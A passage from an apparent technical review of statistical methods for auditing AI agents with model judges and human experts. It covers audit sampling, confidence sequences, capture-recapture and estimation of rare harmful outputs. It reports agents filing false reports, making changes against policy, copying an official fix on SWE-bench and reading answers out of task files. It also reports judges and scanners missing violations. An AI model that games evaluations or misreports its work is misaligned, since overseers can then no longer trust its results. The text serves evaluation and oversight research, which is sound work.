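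In the audit of 100 transcripts, ρ² is about 0.47, so with the judge properly weighted, the audit is as informative as about 159 human labels without a judge. The evaluator has to estimate ρ² from a pilot or an earlier audit before choosing the sample size. Too high an estimate makes the audit too small, so Kim suggests planning with a cautiously low value.

The judge in Im's study would have added almost no precision to a human audit. It passed more than nine in ten of the real failures, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels (ρ²), calculated from the published shares, is about 0.01. An audit would still have corrected the judge's 38-point error, but plain prediction-powered inference (PPI) would have been slightly less precise than the human labels alone.

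A judge can also look accurate without saving any human labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In only 6 of the 56 pairs of models, measuring the judge's s and f took fewer human labels than checking random answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, it took fewer in none of the pairs. These results overstate the judges' usefulness, because they assume unlimited free verdicts and an ideal mix of right and wrong answers for measuring s and f.

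Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would also have been right about 81% of the time. A judge's usefulness depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

The older correction partly explains these results. Under the formula that Choi and colleagues use, the judge in the 500-transcript example would leave precision roughly unchanged, whereas the weighted correction makes 100 audits as precise as about 159 audits without the judge.

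Giving all of a judge's verdicts a single weight can also waste the useful ones. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which predictions rise with the true value in half the cases and fall as it rises in the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ gives the predictions no weight. Using them only in the first half makes the estimate more precise, and it stays unbiased if the same filter applies to the labelled and unlabelled cases. Similarly, an evaluator could use a judge's verdicts only on short transcripts if it judges those well.

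### Using the judge to choose the sample

The evaluator can also group the transcripts by the judge's verdict before sampling any for the experts to read. In the example, experts could read a random 70 of the 350 transcripts that the judge passed and 30 of the 150 that it failed. The evaluator would then average the success rates that the experts found in the two groups, weighted by group size. The standard error would be about 3.3 points, the same as with the weighted correction, but the evaluator would not have to estimate a weight because the group sizes are known.

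Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much each use of the judge contributes. They took fully human-labelled data, revealed a quarter of the labels at a time, and compared the estimates with the full results. The data included three sets of human preferences between answers, and 1,000 answers from each of 19 systems, labelled for whether the cited evidence supported them.

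On the preference data, sorting items into ten groups by the judge's score and sampling each group in proportion to its size cut the mean squared error by 7% to 38%. Adding a linear correction with the best possible weights reduced the remaining error by only 1% to 5% across all the data. Without the groups, the correction reduced the error about as much as the groups had, so the two methods mostly use the same information.

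A further option is to divide the readings unevenly, as in the earlier example of flagged and unflagged transcripts. Ameur and colleagues give each transcript the inclusion probability

$$\pi_i = \min\{1,\ \max\{\pi_{\min},\ c\sqrt{m_i(1-m_i)}\}\}$$

where m_i is the predicted chance that an expert would pass it and c is set to meet the budget. In the example, the rule would assign 77 readings to the transcripts that the judge passed and 23 to the others, instead of 70 and 30. This lowers the variance by only 2%.

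The predictions have to come from a pilot audit. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the variance of a uniform audit was 7.7% above the lowest possible. Learning the probabilities from a pilot reduced this excess to 1.8% with 500,000 transcripts, but only to 7.6% with 20,000. For a few thousand transcripts, a uniform audit is probably just as good.

Uneven sampling can also increase error when the judge is overconfident. Liu and colleagues assigned more human readings to score groups where the judge was less certain, and the change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase, depending on the system. For the worst-affected system, the judge was almost certain about the highest-scoring group, so the rule cut that group's readings from 25 to 5, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. They recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten score groups, or fewer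 if the budget is small.

### Stopping early

An ordinary 95% interval is designed to be calculated once, at a sample size fixed in advance, not rechecked as the audit proceeds until the results look clear. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes, recalculating the interval after every episode. The interval contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the audits.

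A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that allows for repeated looks. The version that Ameur and colleagues use works like a betting game. For each possible success rate θ, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against θ being the true rate. Each new episode t gives the value

$$W_t = m_t-\theta+\frac{R_t}{\pi_t}(y_t-m_t)$$

which is the episode's term in the AIPW formula, minus θ. The gambler bets half the money on the rate being higher than θ and half on its being lower, so one half grows by a factor of 1 + cW_t and the other by 1 − cW_t, for a small constant c. (The full method averages over several values of c.) If θ is the true rate, W_t is zero on average and the bets are fair. The chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval contains every θ against which the gambler has not yet reached 20.

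This guarantee holds simultaneously at every point in the audit, so the evaluator can stop once the interval is narrow enough. In 99.5% of the simulated audits, the intervals contained the true rate at every check. The method assumes one unchanged agent and independently drawn tasks. Without modification, it does not apply to a sample drawn without repeats from 500 fixed transcripts, to several tasks from one codebase, or to an agent that developers update during the audit.

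The intervals are also wider. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more efficient version that learns which items to audit as it goes. On Chatbot Arena data, it needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best existing method. But if the evaluator fixes the sample size beforehand, an ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 labels and no model judge. Stopping early is therefore worthwhile mainly when the evaluator can't say in advance how much precision the decision will require.

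### Reporting possible ranks

Corrected rates still have errors, so sorting agents by them can suggest an order that the data don't support. Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a rank set for each agent, meaning the range of ranks that are consistent with the results. With K agents, the range for agent a is

$$\big[\,1+\#\{\text{agents shown to be better}\},\;\; K-\#\{\text{agents shown to be worse}\}\,\big]$$

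Suppose experts audit 50 transcripts from each of four agents, and the judge is as good as in the example. The standard error of each agent's estimated rate is then about 5.2 points. With intervals of ±13 points, there is about a 95% chance that all four intervals contain the true rates. The rates below are invented.

| Agent | Corrected rate | Interval | Ranks from intervals | Ranks from testing pairs |
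|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 49–75% | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| B | 58% | 45–71% | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 55% | 42–68% | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| D | 30% | 17–43% | 3–4 | 4 |

In the fourth column, one agent counts as better than another only if their intervals don't overlap. The last column shows direct tests of the difference between each pair, with a stricter threshold because there are six pairs. Direct tests are more sensitive, and here they place D last, but neither method can identify the best agent.

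Statistical tests also need to account for tasks that share a source. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations, above the intended limit of 5%. Basing the tests on repositories instead of single tasks reduced the rate to 3.5%.

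More precise rates do not guarantee a better choice of system. When Liu and colleagues used the judge's uncertainty to distribute the readings, the rates became more accurate for 13 of the 19 systems, but the chance of picking the best system fell from 99.1% to 97.2%. An evaluator who mainly wants to pick the best system should use past data to test how often the sampling plan does so.

### Rare misbehaviour

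A random audit contains few cases of a rare behaviour, so it gives little information about how many the judge misses. Suppose 5 of an agent's 500 transcripts contain a false report, and the judge flags 2 of them and nothing else. A random audit of 100 transcripts has a 51% chance of including none of the 3 that the judge missed. The experts would then agree with the judge on every audited transcript. The correction and the estimated standard error would both be zero, so the evaluator would report a rate of 0.4% with no apparent uncertainty when the true rate is 1%. If the audit included one of the missed cases, the estimate would be 1.4%.

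*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that the number of labels needed to estimate a failure rate to a given relative precision is inversely proportional to that rate. Two thousand attempts per model typically show no failures, and the paper cautions that a count of zero is not an estimate of the rate.

Giving suspicious transcripts a higher inclusion probability helps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) uses this approach to estimate what share of views on a platform go to content that breaks its rules. The system samples more heavily from content that is widely viewed or that a model scores as risky, then weights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. However, a language model labels the sample, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of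 those labels.

Sampling suspicious cases works poorly if the behaviour looks harmless to the judge. In Im's sample of 120 conversations, people found 11 in which the agent made a change that company policy did not allow. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy document, and passed 10 when given the full conversations instead of shortened ones. A simple script caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed anything in a task that called for no change. A record of the agent's actions can therefore be a better guide than the judge to which transcripts the experts should read.

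### Errors in the human labels

The correction treats the experts' labels as the truth, so their mistakes carry over into the corrected rate. Im's two annotators had a kappa of 0.69 on whether the agent handled the request correctly. Their kappa on whether it followed company policy was only 0.31, even after they had met to agree on the criteria and judged every conversation again. The judge and the three other automatic methods Im tested all did slightly worse on the policy question than a rule that marked every conversation as compliant.

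In the earlier example, two experts read the same 40 transcripts, and one passed 52.5% while the other passed 42.5%. A corrected rate based on the first expert's labels would be about 10 points higher than one based on the second's, and its standard error of 3.5 points would not account for this disagreement. The experts should also read the transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they deferred to the judge, the differences between their labels and its verdicts would shrink, and the corrected rate would move back towards the judge's.

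## Estimating what nobody found

Random audits include few cases of rare misbehaviour, so evaluators often search for cases instead, using a scanner, a red team or several model judges. Experts then check only what the search finds. Their verdicts give the search's precision but only a lower bound on its recall, because nobody has read the rest.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, work out what an evaluator can learn from such a search. They assume unlimited data, so the limits they find don't come from small samples. In their hypothetical example, a conference receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200 of them, and human experts accept 120 of the 200, so precision is 60%. If none of the other 800 papers is good enough to accept, recall is 100%. If all 800 are, recall is 120/920, or 13%. The experts' verdicts are consistent with any recall in that range.

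| Evidence | What the evaluator knows | What it establishes about recall |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Which papers each AI reviewer nominated | Nothing |
| Acceptance | Experts accepted 120 of the 200 | 13–100% |
| Overlap | Which reviewers nominated each accepted paper | 13–44%, under an assumption about the reviewers |
| Audit | Experts' verdicts on a random sample of the other 800 | An estimate as precise as the budget allows |

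Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they are right, because they may all rely on the same features, such as polished writing. They would then nominate the same papers whether or not polished papers are good. Adding more such reviewers doesn't help. If 70% of polished papers are acceptable and the reviewers can't see anything else that matters, any rule for combining their votes will be wrong about at least 30% of those papers. As with panels of model judges, an evaluator can work out error rates from the votes alone only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and can't confirm that independence from the votes.

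### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. Let n₁ be the number in the first catch, n₂ the number in the second, and m the number of marked fish in the second. If the two catches are independent, the marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the lake's whole population N:

$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

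Subtracting the fish that turned up at least once leaves the number never caught. If b fish were only in the first catch, c only in the second and d in both, that number is

$$M = \frac{bc}{d}$$

A small overlap therefore implies many misses. For the conference, Chang and Zhang split the 120 accepted papers by who nominated them. Each reviewer alone nominated 30, each pair nominated 6 that the third reviewer did not, and all three nominated 12. Among the papers that reviewer 3 passed over, reviewer 1 alone nominated 30, reviewer 2 alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. The formula gives 30 × 30/6 = 150 missed papers, so recall is 120/270, or 44%.

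Chang and Zhang use the formula as a minimum, so they need only assume positive dependence, which is weaker than independence. Here it means that a good paper nominated by one reviewer is at least as likely as other good papers to be nominated by another. The covariance between two searchers' finds has the same sign as Md − bc, so positive dependence implies that M is at least bc/d. The assumption is reasonable when some items are easier than others for every searcher to spot. Papers that no AI reviewer could recognise as good don't affect the overlap, so the number missed could still be far above 150, and the lower limit on recall stays at 13%.

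The evaluator can also compare reviewer 1 with the other two combined, which gives 30 × 66/24, or about 83 missed papers. Each comparison that satisfies the assumption gives a valid minimum, so the evaluator uses the largest, which is 150.

The assumption can fail when auditors specialise. Suppose a set contains 100 bad transcripts from coding tasks and 100 from email tasks. One auditor finds 90% of the coding cases and 10% of the email cases, and another does the reverse. If they work independently within each type of task, both find 18 cases, each finds 82 that the other misses, and both miss 18. The formula estimates 82 × 82/18, or about 374 missed cases, roughly 20 times the true number. Applied to coding alone, it gives 81 × 1/9 = 9, which is correct, and it gives the same correct result for email.

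Similar searchers have the opposite effect and make the estimate too low. In the earlier leave-out test, auditors 1 and 2 used the same model. They shared 13 behaviours, and each found one that the other didn't, so the formula estimates that they missed 1 × 1/13, or practically none. The red team then found six more. Treating the two auditors as one searcher and comparing them with the red team gives an estimate of 10 × 6/5 = 12 further behaviours that all three missed. This estimate is rough because the overlap is only five behaviours.

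### Finds made only once

The statistician I. J. Good published a related idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If an evaluator draws n items at random and f₁ kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next item is of a new kind is about f₁/n. Each of the n items is equally likely to have been drawn last, and the last item is new only if its kind appears nowhere else in the sample. If a random sample contains 40 bad transcripts and six kinds of misbehaviour appear exactly once, the next bad transcript has about a 6/40 = 15% chance of showing a new kind.

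Chang and Zhang adapt this to ask what another searcher would add. They assume the searchers are interchangeable, meaning swapping their names would not change the probabilities of who finds what. If f₁ items were each found by only one of k searchers, the next searcher will add at most f₁/k items on average. To add an item, the new searcher must find it when all k others missed it. That can't be more likely than finding it when a particular k − 1 of them missed it, which has the same probability as a given one of the original searchers being the only one of the k to find it.

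At the conference, 90 accepted papers were each nominated by only one reviewer, so a fourth reviewer would add at most 30 on average. The bound does not apply to a new kind of searcher. Of the behaviours that Auditors 1 and 2 found, two were found by only one of them, so another auditor of the same kind should add at most one, but the red team added six.

### Auditing what the search left out

Without assumptions about the searchers, we can't find out how much they missed unless we read some of what they left out. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from inside the selected set can't establish any useful limit on what lies outside it.

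In the conference example, experts can estimate the number of missed papers to within 50, at 95% confidence, by reading a random 192 of the other 800. The number they need to read doesn't depend on how many AI reviewers there were. If the experts accept 36 of the 192, the estimate is 150 missed papers, give or take 50, and recall is between 38% and 55%. If they accept 12, the estimate is 50 and its upper limit is 100, which is below the overlap formula's estimate of 150. In that case, the reviewers' finds were probably not positively dependent.

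If the conference can get 200 more expert reviews, this audit could use nearly all of them. Adding a fourth AI reviewer might require far fewer, since experts would read only its new nominations, but it wouldn't show how many good papers remain unfound.

In legal document review, lawyers call this kind of audit an elusion test. Elusion is the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, large enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

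A low elusion rate can still mean low recall. Suppose a review finds 5,000 relevant documents and leaves a million unread. If 24 of a random 2,399 unread documents turn out to be relevant, elusion is only 1%. But 1% of a million is 10,000 missed documents, so the review found only about a third of the relevant ones. Because of sampling error, recall could be from about 25% to 44%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can estimate recall, partly by quoting a margin of error as though it applied to recall.

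*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows how misleading a small sample can be. In one scenario, a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant, so true recall is 0.25. An evaluator samples 100 documents from each group. The recall estimates average 0.31, because undercounting the relevant documents left behind raises the estimate more than overcounting them lowers it. About one in 20 samples of the documents left behind contains no relevant ones, which makes estimated recall 1.0. Someone evaluating their own search can therefore make it look better by taking a smaller sample.

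Webber found that intervals based on the normal distribution often fail to contain the true recall. The method Webber recommends instead has four steps:

1. For each group, use the sample to work out how probable each possible number of relevant documents is.
2. Draw one number at random for each group, using those probabilities.
3. Calculate recall from the two numbers.
4. Repeat many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

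If the samples contain the expected 50 and three relevant documents, the interval is roughly 11% to 54%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the count of three, so the evaluator would do better to read more of the documents that the search did not retrieve.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also work out how large an audit must be to show that few relevant items remain. To rule out m or more misses among N₀ excluded items, auditors must read on the order of N₀/m of them, even if they find no misses and use earlier results to choose each item. In the running example, the scanner left 1,900 transcripts unflagged. If experts make no mistakes and find no missed cases, they must read about 490 of these transcripts to rule out ten or more missed cases at 95% confidence, and 1,805 to rule out any.

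These guarantees hold only if the evaluator commits to the search method and the audit plan before looking at the audit labels. If developers improve the scanner to catch cases the audit showed it had missed, certifying the new version requires a fresh, newly labelled sample.

### When the readers find nothing

A clean sample is weaker evidence if readers sometimes overlook violations. If a share v of transcripts contains a violation and a reader recognises one with probability s, each randomly drawn transcript has a probability vs of producing a find. The chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is (1 − vs)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of v or more at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires

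$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - vs)}$$

For a violation rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the product vs is 0.04, and n is 2.996/0.0408 = 73.4, which rounds up to 74 transcripts. With 50% sensitivity, vs is 0.025 and n is 119.

| Rate to rule out | Readers catch all violations | Readers catch 80% | Readers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

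The calculation assumes that transcripts are independent and that readers raise no false alarms, or that someone checks every alarm. In the running example, experts read 50 transcripts per agent. If they catch 80% of the false reports they read and find none from one agent, that agent's true rate of false reports could still be about 7%.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used this calculation to plan their study, rounding to 75 transcripts for human readers and 120 for automated scanners. (Their appendix also gives 99 and 199 transcripts for a rate of 2.5%, but those figures match a rate of 3%.) They were looking for flaws in benchmarks, not misbehaviour by agents, but the problem of rare cases in long transcripts is the same. They built scanners for four types of flaw:

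- **Ground truth access:** the agent can get hold of information that gives the answer away.
- **Tool failure:** software or a website that the agent needs doesn't work.
- **Answer format ambiguity:** the task doesn't specify the format well enough, so a correct answer can fail.
- **Guessing vulnerability:** the agent can pass by guessing.

They tested the scanners on transcripts from five benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), CORE-Bench (reproducing research), KernelBench (writing code for graphics chips), tau2-bench (customer service) and CVE-Bench (exploiting security flaws). Five people made 742 judgments on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant a clear violation. For each benchmark, the researchers aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, then weighted the results to represent the full set. The table gives sensitivity followed by specificity, the share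 of sound transcripts that the scanner left unflagged.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.42 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| Tool failure | 0.74 / 0.89 | 0.17 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.83 |
| Answer format ambiguity | 0.25 / 0.97 | 0.45 / 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.87 |
| Guessing vulnerability | 0.93 / 0.86 | 0.44 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.83 |

Mohl and colleagues had called their 50% sensitivity for scanners conservative, but five of the eight single-model results fall below it. At a sensitivity of 0.17, ruling out a 5% violation rate would take 351 clean transcripts, not 120. The estimates are also uncertain because the sample was short of the 100 confirmed violations the researchers wanted for measuring sensitivity. It contained 62 for ground truth access and only 10 for tool failure. The 95% interval for Sonnet's sensitivity to tool failure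 runs from 0 to 0.46, and if the sensitivity were 0, no number of clean transcripts would be enough.

GPT-5.4's score for answer format ambiguity depends heavily on the weighting. It caught 14 of the 20 confirmed violations in the sample, or 70%. But the six it missed came from the unflagged transcripts, which were thinly sampled, so each counts for more and the weighted figure is 25%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

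The scanners still found real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, agents had to run some code and report the label of a line in the resulting plot, but the label was written in the plotting script, so they could read it there without running the code. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent found the official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

Evaluators can also measure a searcher's recall when they already know the full answer. In *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents had to retrieve all the passages of a hidden document, given only its abstract. The best agent retrieved 42.5% of the passages from Wikipedia articles and 29.2% from surveys of machine learning research. Agents also estimated how much they had found, and *SeekerGym* corrected those estimates using documents with known answers. The correction is reliable only for documents similar to the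 ones used to make it.

Planting violations in transcripts has the same limitation. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents access to the answers, the agents often still did the task honestly. Instructing agents to reveal that they had the answers produced violations that the scanners almost always flagged, but these were far less realistic. A scanner's success with obvious violations is weak evidence that it would detect subtle ones.

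### Missed cases and unknown kinds

A finite set of transcripts contains a fixed number of missed cases, which a random audit can estimate. The audit can also cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named, if experts note anything wrong instead of working only from a list. If they read 200 random transcripts from the 2,000 and see no new kind, all the unlisted kinds together probably affect less than about 1.5% of the set, assuming the experts would have recognised them.

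Legal reviewers also distinguish between missing more documents of a familiar kind and missing a whole topic. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) calculates that even at 50% recall, the missed documents contain a topic absent from the found ones in less than 5% of cases. That figure seems to apply to topics common enough to have a 95% chance of appearing among the found documents. If the documents are split randomly into found and missed halves, a rarer topic with a 50% chance of appearing in each half has a 25% chance of appearing only in the missed half. A scanner's misses are not a random half, because it may miss every case of a kind it wasn't designed to recognise.

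The kinds of misbehaviour an agent might show across all possible prompts are harder to count, because nobody can list those prompts to make a sampling frame. Capture-recapture and Good-Turing don't solve this, because both generalise only to searches similar to those already made. If developers give an agent a new tool, such as access to a bank account, it may misbehave in ways that no earlier search could have revealed.

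### Extrapolating to very rare outputs

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of an output too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. They must define the output precisely enough for a program or model judge to recognise it, so these methods can't discover unknown kinds of misbehaviour. They also need assumptions to infer the probability from what they can observe.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often small language models would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) on random inputs. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked its estimates against about 4.3 billion random samples.

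One approach was importance sampling, which draws from an altered process that produces the rare event more often, then weights each result to correct for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of x and q(x) is the altered one, the estimate from n draws is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where h is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The weighting follows the same principle as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The other approach, activation extrapolation, recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and split each into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent.

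Importance sampling did better in these tests, but it works only if the search finds inputs that cause the event. Both approaches also needed a formally specified probability for each input. Wu and Hilton chose every input token independently, but the tokens in real users' inputs depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same problem and found that searching for inputs often failed on the rarest events and gave an estimate of zero, while the independence assumption tended to make estimates too high. Their own method reaches the rare event through a series of easier steps. If one activation in ten passes each of six successive thresholds, the probability of passing all six is one in a million. The estimates are only as good as the method's fitted model of how activations vary. The method had less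 bias than the independence method, but someone much more worried about underestimating a risk than overestimating it might still prefer the one that tends to overestimate.

Other researchers keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a bad response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of them when it generated one response per request, taking the most likely token at every step. After 10,000 random responses per request, it had complied at least once with 74%. They then used importance sampling, altering the model's activations to make harmful responses more common. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates.

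Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful response. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for one of 25 rewordings it was 19%. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when another user words it differently. Ten thousand ordinary responses are also too few to check the one-in-a-million figure. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on a model judge to recognise harm.

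In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by altering the model's weights instead. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Most of the events were simple, such as a certain token appearing in the output, because the researchers needed to know the true probabilities.

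They warn that importance sampling can miss an entire way for the event to happen without any sign of it. For example, a harmful output might have two routes, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered model raises the first route to one in ten and leaves the second unchanged. A thousand samples will contain about 100 harmful outputs, all by the first route and all with the same weight, so the estimate will look precise, but it will be one in a million, half the true figure. In about one run in a thousand, the second route will appear, and the estimate will jump to about one in a thousand. The method is unbiased over all possible runs, but almost every run gives an answer that is too low.

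Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk from many more prompts than they tested. They estimated each test prompt's chance of producing the bad behaviour, then extrapolated from the ten highest to the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. Their formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. It implies that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the negative base-10 logarithm has halved from 6 to 3. It would halve again to 1.5 for 10,000 prompts, so the forecast is 10^−1.5, or about 3%, and for 100,000 prompts it is about 18%.

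In tests that used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of prompts from the same source, and the forecast assumes that the ten highest probabilities already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. If only a few prompts in a million use a trick that works on the model, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none of them, so its ten highest values won't reflect the trick. Attackers can also change their prompts once they see how the model responds, so the prompts it receives after release may no longer resemble the ones in the test.
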